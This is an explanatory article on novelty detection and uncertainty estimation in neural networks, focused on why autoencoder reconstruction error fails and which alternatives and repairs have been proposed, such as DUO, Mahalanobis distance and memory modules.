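# Novelty detection and uncertainty estimation in neural networks: why they remain unsolved, and the alternatives to autoencoder reconstruction error

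## The task, the kinds of uncertainty and the measures

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input is unlike a model's training data, usually with only normal examples to learn from. Uncertainty estimation is the related task of measuring how uncertain a model's answer is. Both matter because a neural network returns an answer for any input. A classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, divides 100% of its probability among those classes whatever the input. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will still split its probability between "cat" and "dog" when given a picture of a fox or a tax form.

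*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the difficulty to the closed-world assumption behind most models, which is that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and any others, such as a selfie uploaded to a food classifier, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

A detector consists of a novelty score s(x), computed for each input x, and a threshold. When the score exceeds the threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the system can refuse to answer or hand the case to a person. Here a higher score means a more novel input, though Yang and colleagues use the opposite convention. One of the simplest scores is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which is one minus the classifier's highest class probability. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang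 and colleagues, 2025) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with introducing out-of-distribution detection in 2017. Designers often set the threshold using in-distribution data alone, because they can't collect examples of every unfamiliar input that might occur. They score some held-out normal inputs and place the threshold so that, say, 95% of them fall below it.

### Neighbouring tasks and kinds of shift

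Researchers have worked on versions of this task under several names. Yang and colleagues sort them as follows.

| Task | Normal data | What should raise an alarm | Must the system also classify normal inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | One whole, without sub-classes | Any departure from a defined normality, in appearance or in class | No |
| Novelty detection | One class or several | New classes | No |
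| Open-set recognition | Several classes | New classes | Yes |
| OOD detection | Usually several classes | New classes, typically from another dataset | Usually |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a given collection | Anything markedly different from that majority | No |

A system that trains on six of the ten handwritten digits and flags the other four performs novelty detection. If it must also identify the six familiar digits correctly, the task is open-set recognition. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is much the same problem, but its benchmarks usually treat one whole dataset as familiar and another as novel, for instance CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Outlier detection has no separate training phase, so the algorithm receives the whole collection at once and picks out the unusual members.

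Researchers use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) distinguish novelty detection, where the training data are clean, from anomaly detection, where they may contain a few abnormal samples, but note that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead define novelty detection as concerning surprises in familiar contexts, and OOD detection as concerning data from entirely unfamiliar ones. When comparing two results, it is therefore better to ignore the label and check what the training set contained and which test samples were counted as novel.

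The second check depends mostly on the kind of shift. Let P(X, Y) denote the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes P(X), how the inputs look, but leaves P(Y | X), the correct label for a given input, unchanged. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training photographs show dogs on grass. Semantic shift introduces classes that the model never trained on, such as foxes for a cat-and-dog classifier.

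Most work on OOD detection aims to flag semantic shift only. A detector that rejects a picture of a dog in a raincoat may throw away a correct answer, because the picture still shows a dog. Yang and colleagues mention exceptions, such as medical images, where a designer may want a model to decline anything that deviates from its training distribution, and game-playing systems that cannot transfer to another environment. They therefore offer a broader definition, under which OOD detection should catch the inputs to which a model cannot, or is not meant to, generalise. On that definition, novelty depends partly on what the model is for, so it cannot be determined from the input alone.

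The two shifts are also hard to tell apart using only unlabelled inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, points out that nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption, because it concerns labels, which are missing when the model is in use. If the assumption is false, the system may fail silently.

OOD inputs also differ in their distance from the training data. Near OOD inputs closely resemble it, as a fox resembles a dog, while far OOD inputs, such as the tax form, do not. Even far OOD inputs can be hard to detect. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, reported that detectors for large-scale images still could not reliably flag random noise of a kind they had not seen.

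### Unfamiliar inputs and unsure models

People often confuse whether an input is unlike the training data with whether the model is unsure of its answer, but either can happen without the other. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier's training set includes many blurred photos taken at dusk, half of cats and half of dogs, that even the owners could not tell apart. For a new photo of this sort, the right output is about 50% for each class, so the model should be unsure even though the input is familiar. The fox is novel, but it has a muzzle, pointed ears and fur, so the network may well return "dog" at 99%.

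Lu and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from two tasks that concern the model's answer: misclassification detection, which looks for wrong predictions on ID data, and selective classification, in which a model abstains when its confidence is too low. Confident mistakes are fairly common even without distribution shift. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, that the classifier EfficientNet mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

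Many detectors use a measure of the model's uncertainty as their novelty score. The rationale, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give it in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, is that epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from lack of knowledge, should be highest on out-of-distribution inputs. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it adjusts a network's answers on the training data and does not directly constrain its output elsewhere. Some researchers also argue that such scores measure the wrong thing altogether.

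### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone guessing how a coin will land has a fifty-fifty chance of being right, and so does someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Only the uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would remove it.

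The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setting, though. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, two classes overlap when the learner has only one feature of each case, so some cases stay ambiguous however much data it collects. Adding a second feature separates the classes. A better camera might likewise remove uncertainty that seemed irreducible in the snapshots at dusk. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than an intrinsic property of the data.

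"Epistemic" also has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in ordinary speech. It usually refers to uncertainty in a model's parameters after training, according to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the field's vocabulary with that of physicists. An estimate based on this meaning leaves out uncertainty about whether the type of model is suitable, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count as epistemic.

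The standard way of putting numbers on the two parts uses entropy. For a probability distribution p over several classes c, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Now take M models, all of them plausible given the training data, which output distributions p₁, …, p_M for the same input, and let p̄ be the average of those distributions. Then

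H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I,

or, in words, total uncertainty = expected entropy + mutual information. The expected entropy is the uncertainty that remains inside each model taken alone, and it serves as the aleatoric part. The mutual information I is the amount that one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which model is right. It serves as the epistemic part. In the full Bayesian version the average runs over the posterior, the distribution over model weights after seeing the data. For a finite set of models, plain arithmetic averages take its place, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sets out.

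If one model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Each model alone has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats. The remaining 0.368 nats are epistemic, because each model assigns high probability to a different class. If both models output (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but each model alone already has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the epistemic part is zero.

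| Outputs of the two models | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The total is the same for the first three pairs, so a familiar but ambiguous photo scores as high as an input on which the models disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore warn that entropy alone can mislead as an OOD score. Mutual information can also mislead. Models that output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, yet the epistemic part is only 0.020 nats. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Wimmer and colleagues' objection that mutual information stays low despite real disagreement when the individual predictions are diffuse. And if both models return "dog" at 99% for the fox,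 both parts of the decomposition are too small to flag it.

The entropy of the averaged prediction was still the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty when *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reviewed the alternatives. Criticism has grown since. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists desirable properties of an epistemic measure that mutual information lacks, such as reaching its maximum under complete ignorance. It also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain non-trivial aleatoric uncertainty. This is a serious problem because the estimators are meant to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

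*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that, under a stronger form of calibration, the aleatoric estimate for an input equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over the group of inputs it belongs to. The guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is calibrated in this way, which a developer can check on data like the training set but seldom on other data.

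### AUROC, FPR95 and calibration

Papers on OOD detection usually report two numbers, one of which is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

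Unlike AUROC, which does not depend on a particular threshold, FPR95 is measured at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives 95%. The name can be confusing because ID is the positive class, so a "false positive" is a novel input that the detector accepted.

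Neither number accounts for how rare novel inputs are, which heavily affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, 100 of them are novel, and the detector has an FPR95 of 60%. At the 95% threshold, it catches 40 novel inputs and misses 60. It also rejects 5% of the 99,900 ID inputs, which adds 4,995 false alarms, so only 40 of its 5,035 alarms, or 0.8%, are right. Even with an FPR95 of zero, the detector would catch all 100 novel inputs but 98% of its 5,095 alarms would still be false. To catch the same 40 inputs with half its alarms right, it could raise only 40 false alarms, so it would have to accept about 99.96% of ID inputs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for high recall together with a low false-alarm rate to prevent alarm fatigue, in which operators stop heeding warnings because so many have been false.

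Calibration concerns the model's stated confidence and doesn't involve a novelty score. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Because calibration is a property of averages, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Good calibration on familiar data is also weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data. The cat-and-dog classifier could have perfectly calibrated probabilities for cats and dogs and still return 99% confidence for every fox. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* describes calibration on data unlike the training set as the greater challenge.

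### How the problem came to be listed as open

Statisticians and engineers had studied anomalies for decades before AI safety researchers took up the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered it in a section on robustness to distributional change. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to often perform well on data from a distribution it was not trained on, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or get human input. Some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make errors on noisy ones with high confidence. In their hypothetical example, a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet tries to wash one with soap. They worried particularly about safety checks that rely on trained networks, because these can fail just when the data become unusual.

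Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues again listed both anomaly detection and calibration as unsolved. They said the main difficulty is that the features networks learn often don't work for new kinds of anomalies. They also wanted detectors to flag an anomaly and help an operator find its source and judge whether it is a nuisance or a hazard.

Researchers still consider the problem unsolved. Tamang and colleagues, citing earlier work, wrote in July 2025 that best practices for detecting shift in high-dimensional real-world data are not yet definitively established. In July 2026 Gillis and Trappenberg found fairly consistent evidence on methods, with deep ensembles (several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights) setting the standard. They found it less settled how to measure uncertainty. The open problems they list include finding epistemic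 measures for classification that need little compute, explaining how disagreement within an ensemble relates to calibration under covariate shift, and, for language models, finding any principled measure that stays calibrated when conditions change. They decline to name a best measure for OOD detection among those they compare, because the best choice depends on the ensemble and the kind of shift.

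## Reconstruction error and why it fails

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, is one of the most common novelty scores. Engineers use it in industrial inspection, medical imaging, video surveillance and intrusion detection, partly because it needs normal examples but no labels. The method assumes that a network trained only on normal inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, which is often true, but the training does not guarantee it.

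### How an autoencoder scores novelty

The encoder, which is the first half of the network, turns an input x of n numbers into a code y of d numbers, where d is usually much smaller than n. The narrow layer that holds the code is the bottleneck. The decoder then turns y into a reconstruction x̂ of the same size as the input. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the two:

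e(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_j − x̂_j)².

Training adjusts both halves to make this error small on normal data. A code of 50 numbers can't store 784 arbitrary pixel values, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as the smooth strokes of handwritten digits. An input that lacks those regularities should lose more information in the compression and have a larger error.

The threshold is also set using normal data. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) credits Japkowicz and colleagues with the basic method, which based the threshold on the largest error on any training example. A single odd training image can make this threshold very high. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) instead uses a high percentile of the training errors.

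Richter and Roy built this check into a robot that navigated by camera. A neural network let the robot move quickly through the kinds of places it had trained on, but such networks can make erratic predictions on unfamiliar images. Richter and Roy doubted that ensembles and the other uncertainty methods of the time would give accurate warnings on images so unlike the training data. They therefore used an autoencoder to judge whether each image was novel, and when it was, the robot switched to a cautious default behaviour. In familiar types of environment the robot drove 50% faster than a baseline that always drove cautiously. In novel ones it slowed down and collected more training data. Richter adds in his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, that the robot could start with no training and gradually become familiar with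 more kinds of environment.

In this design, a false alarm only slows the robot down. A missed alarm is worse because the robot then drives fast on predictions that may be unreliable. The system's safety therefore depends on whether novel images produce large reconstruction errors.

### Zero error far from the data

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that linear autoencoders, the simplest kind, reconstruct some points arbitrarily far from the training data with zero error. Their proof builds on a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp.

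The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most. Suppose that the data have mean zero. Write each input x as a row of n numbers, and let the columns of a matrix V be the d directions, each of length one. PCA encodes x as y = xV and decodes y as yVᵀ, so

x̂ = xVVᵀ.

Geometrically, x̂ is the point nearest to x on the flat surface that the d directions span, which is a line if d = 1 and a plane if d = 2. Now choose any code c and let a = cVᵀ, which is a point on that surface. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

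aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The reconstruction of a is a itself, so its error is zero, however large c is. The distance from a training point x to a is at least |xV − c|, the distance between their codes. Because a finite training set has only finitely many codes, a large enough c puts a beyond any chosen distance from every training point.

A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder each only multiply by a matrix, reduces to the same case. When training reaches the best solution, its encoder matrix is VC and its decoder matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ, for some invertible matrix C. Their product is again VVᵀ, so the rest of the proof applies. Bouman and Heskes extend the proof to data whose mean is not zero.

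Suppose normal points lie close to the diagonal y = x, with coordinates between 0 and 2, and each point is encoded as one number. The best line through the data is the diagonal, and projecting a point onto it replaces both coordinates with their average. The normal point (1.0, 1.1) becomes (1.05, 1.05), with a mean squared error of 0.0025. The point (1, 3), which is far from the diagonal, becomes (2, 2), with an error of 1, so the detector catches it easily. But (100, 100) is already on the diagonal, so its error is 0. It therefore scores as more normal than (1.0, 1.1), although it is about fifty times as far from the origin as the farthest training point.

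The error measures distance from the surface but not distance along it. This also helps explain why the method often works. With 784 pixels and a code of 50 numbers, a random direction has on average about 94% of its squared length perpendicular to the surface, so an input that departs from the data in a random direction will have a large error. The method can miss inputs that differ from normal data in the same way that normal data differ from each other, but by much more. For instance, if the training images vary in brightness, an image far brighter than any of them may still reconstruct well.

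### Beyond the edge and between clusters

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many become linear far from the data. Most use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, with boundaries where units switch on or off. A finite network has finitely many boundaries, so any straight path away from the data eventually crosses the last one. Beyond that point, the network acts as a single linear map, usually plus a constant.

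Training pushes the network to reproduce changes along the directions in which normal data vary. If the last linear piece still reproduces those directions exactly, the error stays low however far the path runs. If it reproduces them only approximately, the error grows slowly and eventually stops being low. Bouman and Heskes's proof that a ReLU autoencoder fails covers only data lying exactly on a diagonal. They treat the claim that the failure extends to other data as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

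In one experiment, small autoencoders with five units on either side of a one-dimensional bottleneck learned to reconstruct 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. An area well outside the distribution had lower reconstruction error than much of the area where the normal points lay. The same thing happened with points scattered around a curve, even with a larger network that could follow the curve better.

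When the normal data formed two clusters, a region of low error also appeared in the gap between them. The encoder and decoder are continuous functions, so as an input moves from one cluster to the other, its reconstruction must also cross the gap, and at some point the input and reconstruction may nearly coincide. Bouman and Heskes suspect that, in their ReLU example, units that training had barely changed from their random starting values also contributed.

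Sigmoid units avoid much of the problem far from the data because their output levels off for large positive or negative inputs, so the reconstruction cannot keep growing with the input. In the sigmoid network, though, some points in the gap between the clusters still had lower error than many normal points. Sigmoids also make deep networks harder to train, so designers of image autoencoders typically use ReLU in most layers and a sigmoid only in the last.

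### Handwritten digits with almost no error

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same failures on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder, a type suited to images, on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Its bottleneck had two numbers, so each code could be plotted as a point on a map. They decoded each point on the map into an artificial image, passed that image through the autoencoder and recorded its reconstruction error. One point, outside the area containing the training digits' codes, gave an image with an error of 0.014. The smallest error on any normal image was 8.47, about 600 times larger. The artificial image shared some strokes with the training digits but did not look like any of them.

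A second autoencoder, trained on the digits 0 and 1, had a small region of very low error where the codes of the two digits met. An image decoded from that region mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the smallest error on normal data was 1.61. No threshold could reject either image and still accept even one normal digit. The errors are presumably sums over pixels, since a mean squared error could not exceed 1 with pixel values between 0 and 1, but only their ratios matter here.

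Bouman and Heskes found these anomalies by searching for them, though. They picked the positions on the map where the error was lowest, and the images came from the decoder, which makes them easy for the same decoder to reproduce. Their result proves that such inputs exist but gives no estimate of how often a camera or scanner would produce one. An attacker trying to evade the detector could run the same search. Some low-error regions were also harmless. One, at the edge of the codes for 1, decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which most users would want the detector to accept.

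The failure was also inconsistent. Bouman and Heskes could easily find a bad region with some choices of normal digits and some random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, but not with others. In some runs a region disappeared after one epoch, or pass through the training data, and returned after the next. A developer could therefore test an autoencoder, find nothing wrong, retrain it on the same data and deploy a faulty one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching every trained autoencoder for such regions before relying on it. A longer code has too many positions to map, so they suggest a gradient-based search, which may miss some regions.

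The problem also occurs without specially constructed anomalies. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on images of 0 and found real images of other digits that had lower reconstruction error than at least 48% of the 0s not used in training.

Rausch and colleagues measured how often this happens in a harder version of an experiment by Richter and Roy. The original experiment tested whether an autoencoder trained on MNIST digits could flag letters in unusual fonts. Rausch and colleagues first repeated it with a threshold at the 99th percentile of the training errors, and the detector accepted all 100 test digits and flagged all 100 letters. They then trained a new autoencoder without the digits 2, 3 and 5. It still recognised letters as novel, but it accepted 83% of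 the 2s, 3s and 5s. The detector missed most of this semantic shift because the new classes looked too much like the old ones. For example, a 3 has similar strokes to an 8 or a 9, so a network that can rebuild those digits can also rebuild most of a 3.

The width of the bottleneck matters a great deal, because a network whose code is as long as the input can learn to copy anything. Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the digit 2 and got an AUROC of 0.90 with a 4-number code, 0.70 with 64 numbers and 0.65 with 798. With 16 numbers the AUROC was still 0.83, but the FPR95 was 100%. Other digits had larger errors than most 2s, but those errors all fell below the threshold that accepts 95% of 2s. For the digit 1, however, every width from 2 to 798 gave an AUROC of at least 0.998. A narrow code prevents plain copying but does not solve the whole problem, since Bouman and Heskes found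 anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructed well with a code of only two numbers.

### Simple inputs and the ideal denoiser

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that squared error can rank inputs in the wrong order even when the model is ideal, so these failures need not come from imperfect training or the shape of a particular network. The paper studies diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. To score an image, one adds random noise to it, has the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. Like an autoencoder's bottleneck, the noise destroys information that the model must then restore.

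Let p be the distribution of ID inputs and q that of OOD inputs. Many clean inputs could have led to the same noisy one, and the ideal denoiser for ID data, D_p, returns their average, weighted by how probable each is under p. This is the answer with the smallest expected squared error. Let D_q be the corresponding ideal denoiser for q. Nobody has D_q in practice, but it helps to explain the error of D_p. When D_p processes a noisy version of an OOD input x, its mistake splits into two parts:

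x − D_p = (x − D_q) + (D_q − D_p).

For a given noisy input, D_q is the average of the possible values of x, so x − D_q averages to zero. The cross term therefore vanishes when one squares both sides and takes the average. The mean error on OOD inputs is the error that even D_q would make, plus the mean squared difference between the two denoisers. On ID inputs, D_p makes only its own unavoidable error. Subtracting gives

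OOD error − ID error = B + M,

where B is the unavoidable error of D_q on q minus that of D_p on p, and M is the mean squared difference between D_q and D_p on noisy OOD inputs. M can't be negative, and it is the part that a novelty detector would want to measure. B only compares how hard the two kinds of input are to denoise. If OOD inputs are easier, B is negative, and if it outweighs M, the OOD inputs get the lower error on average.

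A calculation with Gaussian distributions, which Javid and colleagues also use, shows how this happens. Suppose that each pixel of an ID image is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, that OOD pixels have variance 0.25 instead, and that the noise has variance 1. The ideal ID denoiser halves each noisy pixel, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.50 on ID images. The ideal OOD denoiser divides each noisy pixel by five, which leaves an error of 0.20 on OOD images, so B is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The two denoisers' outputs differ by 0.3 times the noisy pixel, which has variance 1.25 in OOD images, so M is 0.09 × 1.25 = 0.1125. The ID denoiser's error on OOD images is therefore 0.20 + 0.1125 = 0.3125, which is lower than its error of 0.50 on ID images. In images of a thousand pixels, contrast alone would be enough to tell the two sets apart, but reconstruction error would wrongly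 rank the ID images as more novel.

Javid and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. The house numbers of SVHN, used as OOD data, had a lower squared error than the ID data, which was either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of the same collection). To find out why, they compared the ID denoiser with one trained on the house numbers. B was negative for both pairs, and M offset only 18% to 51% of it. The sum of the estimates of B and M differed from the measured gap by at most 8.3%, so the decomposition also describes the trained models fairly well.

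### What DUO adds

The proposed remedy, DUO, keeps the reconstruction error and adds a sensitivity score, which measures how strongly a layer inside the denoiser responds to small changes in the noisy input. To compute this score, DUO shifts the input slightly in 32 random directions, records how the layer's features change, and adds up the size of the response along its three strongest directions. It averages the result over a few noise levels. DUO then uses in-distribution data to put the reconstruction error and sensitivity score on a common scale, and takes their weighted average.

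Normal data that form two groups show most clearly why we might expect sensitivity to help. Suppose the normal values are −1 and +1 and the novel value is 0. Heavy noise hides which group an input came from, so the ideal denoiser returns a value close to 0. The novel input then has almost no error, and the normal ones have an error near 1. But near 0 a small change in the noisy input has the largest effect on which group is more likely, so the denoiser's output changes fastest there. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this for two parallel sheets of data with novel inputs halfway between them. They measure sensitivity inside the network rather than at its output because later layers can weaken the signal.

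They tested DUO on all twelve pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. DUO's average AUROC was 0.897, against 0.838 for EigenScore, the best earlier method in the comparison, and 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, a 2023 method that relies on reconstruction. Some individual results follow.

| ID data | OOD data | DDPM-OOD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |
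| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.657 |

DDPM-OOD does well when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and SVHN is the OOD data, a pair that plain squared error ranks in the wrong order. The proof covers squared error from a single pass at one noise level, so it doesn't apply to every score based on a reconstruction. In the last two rows, though, DDPM-OOD is slightly worse than chance, and DUO is far from reliable.

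On larger images, with faces as ID data and animals or microscope pictures as OOD data, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.826 for GEPC, an earlier diffusion method. On a set of near-OOD pairs, DUO scored 0.835 and EigenScore 0.794. DUO's developers made these measurements themselves, using 500 ID and 500 OOD test images per pair in the main benchmark.

DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 3.62 seconds for DDPM-OOD and 9.48 for EigenScore. It still needs 197 network evaluations per image and a diffusion model trained on the ID data. Training that model takes a lot of computation and may be impossible if the data are scarce. DUO is tuned without OOD data, but it measures whichever layer best separates normal images from rotated and flipped copies of them. This assumes that real novel inputs resemble those copies, which may not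 be true.

### Repairs to autoencoders

Researchers have also proposed changes to the ordinary autoencoder that need less computation. Denouden and colleagues account for distance along the surface by combining the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and the average training code. The Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of the data's spread. In the diagonal example, (100, 100) still has zero error, but its code is far from every training code, so the combined score catches it. The extra computation is small because the detector stores only the average code and a matrix describing the spread.

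They trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and compared the scores at the code length that best suited plain reconstruction error. Adding the distance raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits. FPR95 fell from 72% to 41% for the digit 3 and from 99.8% to 62.5% for 8, but it worsened from 27% to 66% for 5, and the result for 1 was very slightly worse. For some digits the gain was larger with medium-length codes. With 64 numbers, AUROC for the digit 2 rose from 0.70 to 0.94, so the exact choice of code length mattered less. With very long codes, the added distance made detection worse. At 798 numbers, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.60 for 2 and from 0.91 to 0.80 for 0.

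Each of these autoencoders had only one class of normal data, which suits a score based on a single average. Suppose the normal points form two clusters on the diagonal, around (1, 1) and (9, 9). The average code then corresponds to (5, 5), in the empty space between them. That point has zero reconstruction error and zero distance from the average, so the combined score ranks it as the most normal point. Zong and colleagues (2018) modelled the codes with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which can represent separate clusters. Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that measuring distance or density among the codes does not always detect anomalies, because some anomalies have codes close to those of normal data, especially where two classes meet.

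Memory modules, which Gong and colleagues proposed in 2019, restrict what the decoder can produce. The network learns a set of codes typical of normal data, and the decoder receives a combination of these instead of the input's own code. The decoder should therefore have trouble reconstructing inputs far from the normal data. According to Bouman and Heskes, the module does limit reconstruction outside the normal range, but it severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct anything and makes training considerably more complicated. Poorer reconstruction of unusual but normal inputs is likely to cause more false alarms.

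Another approach trains the autoencoder on artificial anomalies. Astrid and colleagues (2021, 2024) add noise to normal examples and train the autoencoder to return the clean originals, so inputs that resemble corrupted examples should come back altered. Bouman and Heskes call the benchmark results promising, but note that nobody has shown how much of the improvement comes from fixing the regions of low error outside the data. Noisy copies of normal inputs mostly stay near the normal data, so they may do little to constrain the network at a point like (100, 100). A related method, ARAE, trains the encoder to give nearly the same code to a normal input and a deliberately perturbed copy. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this makes the detector reliable, because anomalies can have codes close to normal ones.

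Normalised autoencoders, which Yoon and colleagues introduced in 2021, use the reconstruction error e(x) as an energy, so that an input x has a probability density proportional to exp(−e(x)/T), where T is a constant. A density must add up to one over all possible inputs. A linear autoencoder cannot meet this requirement if inputs can be arbitrarily large, because its error is zero along an unbounded surface and the total is infinite. Normalised training therefore has to raise the error where the model reconstructs well but normal data are absent. It does this by repeatedly drawing samples from the model and raising their error, while lowering the error on real data.

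This deals with the cause of the problem more directly than the other repairs. Bouman and Heskes single it out as an example of constraining reconstruction beyond the normal data, but they did not test it. The sampling slows training, and any low-error region that the samples never reach will remain. The score also becomes a kind of likelihood, which has well-known failures as a measure of novelty.

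Rausch and colleagues kept the autoencoder but changed its shape and then its score. They tied the code length to the number of known classes and made the layers shrink quickly towards the bottleneck. The share of unseen digits that the detector missed fell from 83% to 8%. However, they found the best layer sizes by experimenting on the same task, so the improvement may not carry over to other data.

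Rausch and colleagues then replaced squared error with a comparison of labels. A classifier labels both the original image and its reconstruction, and the detector raises an alarm if the labels differ. In their test, with 100 images of each kind, this caught every unseen digit and every letter, but false alarms on familiar digits rose from 8% to 20%. They argue that false alarms matter less for safety than missed novelties, but at that rate a driverless taxi would fall back to its emergency behaviour on one familiar scene in five.

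### Where reconstruction error still performs well

Reconstruction error works well when novel inputs differ from the normal data in their basic structure, as letters in unusual fonts differ from handwritten digits, or when the normal data are simple and uniform. Using reconstruction error alone, Denouden and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.989 for the digit 0 and 0.999 for the digit 1, with FPR95 values of 4% and 0.4%, so adding the Mahalanobis distance could hardly improve the results.

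The decomposition of Javid and colleagues gives a reason for this. Swapping the ID and OOD data reverses the sign of B. House numbers are easier to denoise than the photographs in CIFAR-10, which lowers their error under a model trained on the photographs and makes them harder to detect. When the model is trained on the house numbers instead, B and M both raise the photographs' error. DDPM-OOD's results fit this pattern, with AUROCs of 0.963 to 0.996 whenever SVHN was the ID data. Reconstruction error should therefore work better when the likely novelties are more complex than the normal data, for instance when a camera monitors a plain surface on which almost any object might appear.

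A classifier may catch some of the novel inputs that an autoencoder misses. Rausch and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the seven familiar digits and counted an image as novel if no class had a probability above 99%. The classifier caught 86 of the 100 unseen digits, whereas the first autoencoder had missed 83% of the unseen digits. However, it caught only 31 of the 100 letters.

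## The confidence of a single classifier

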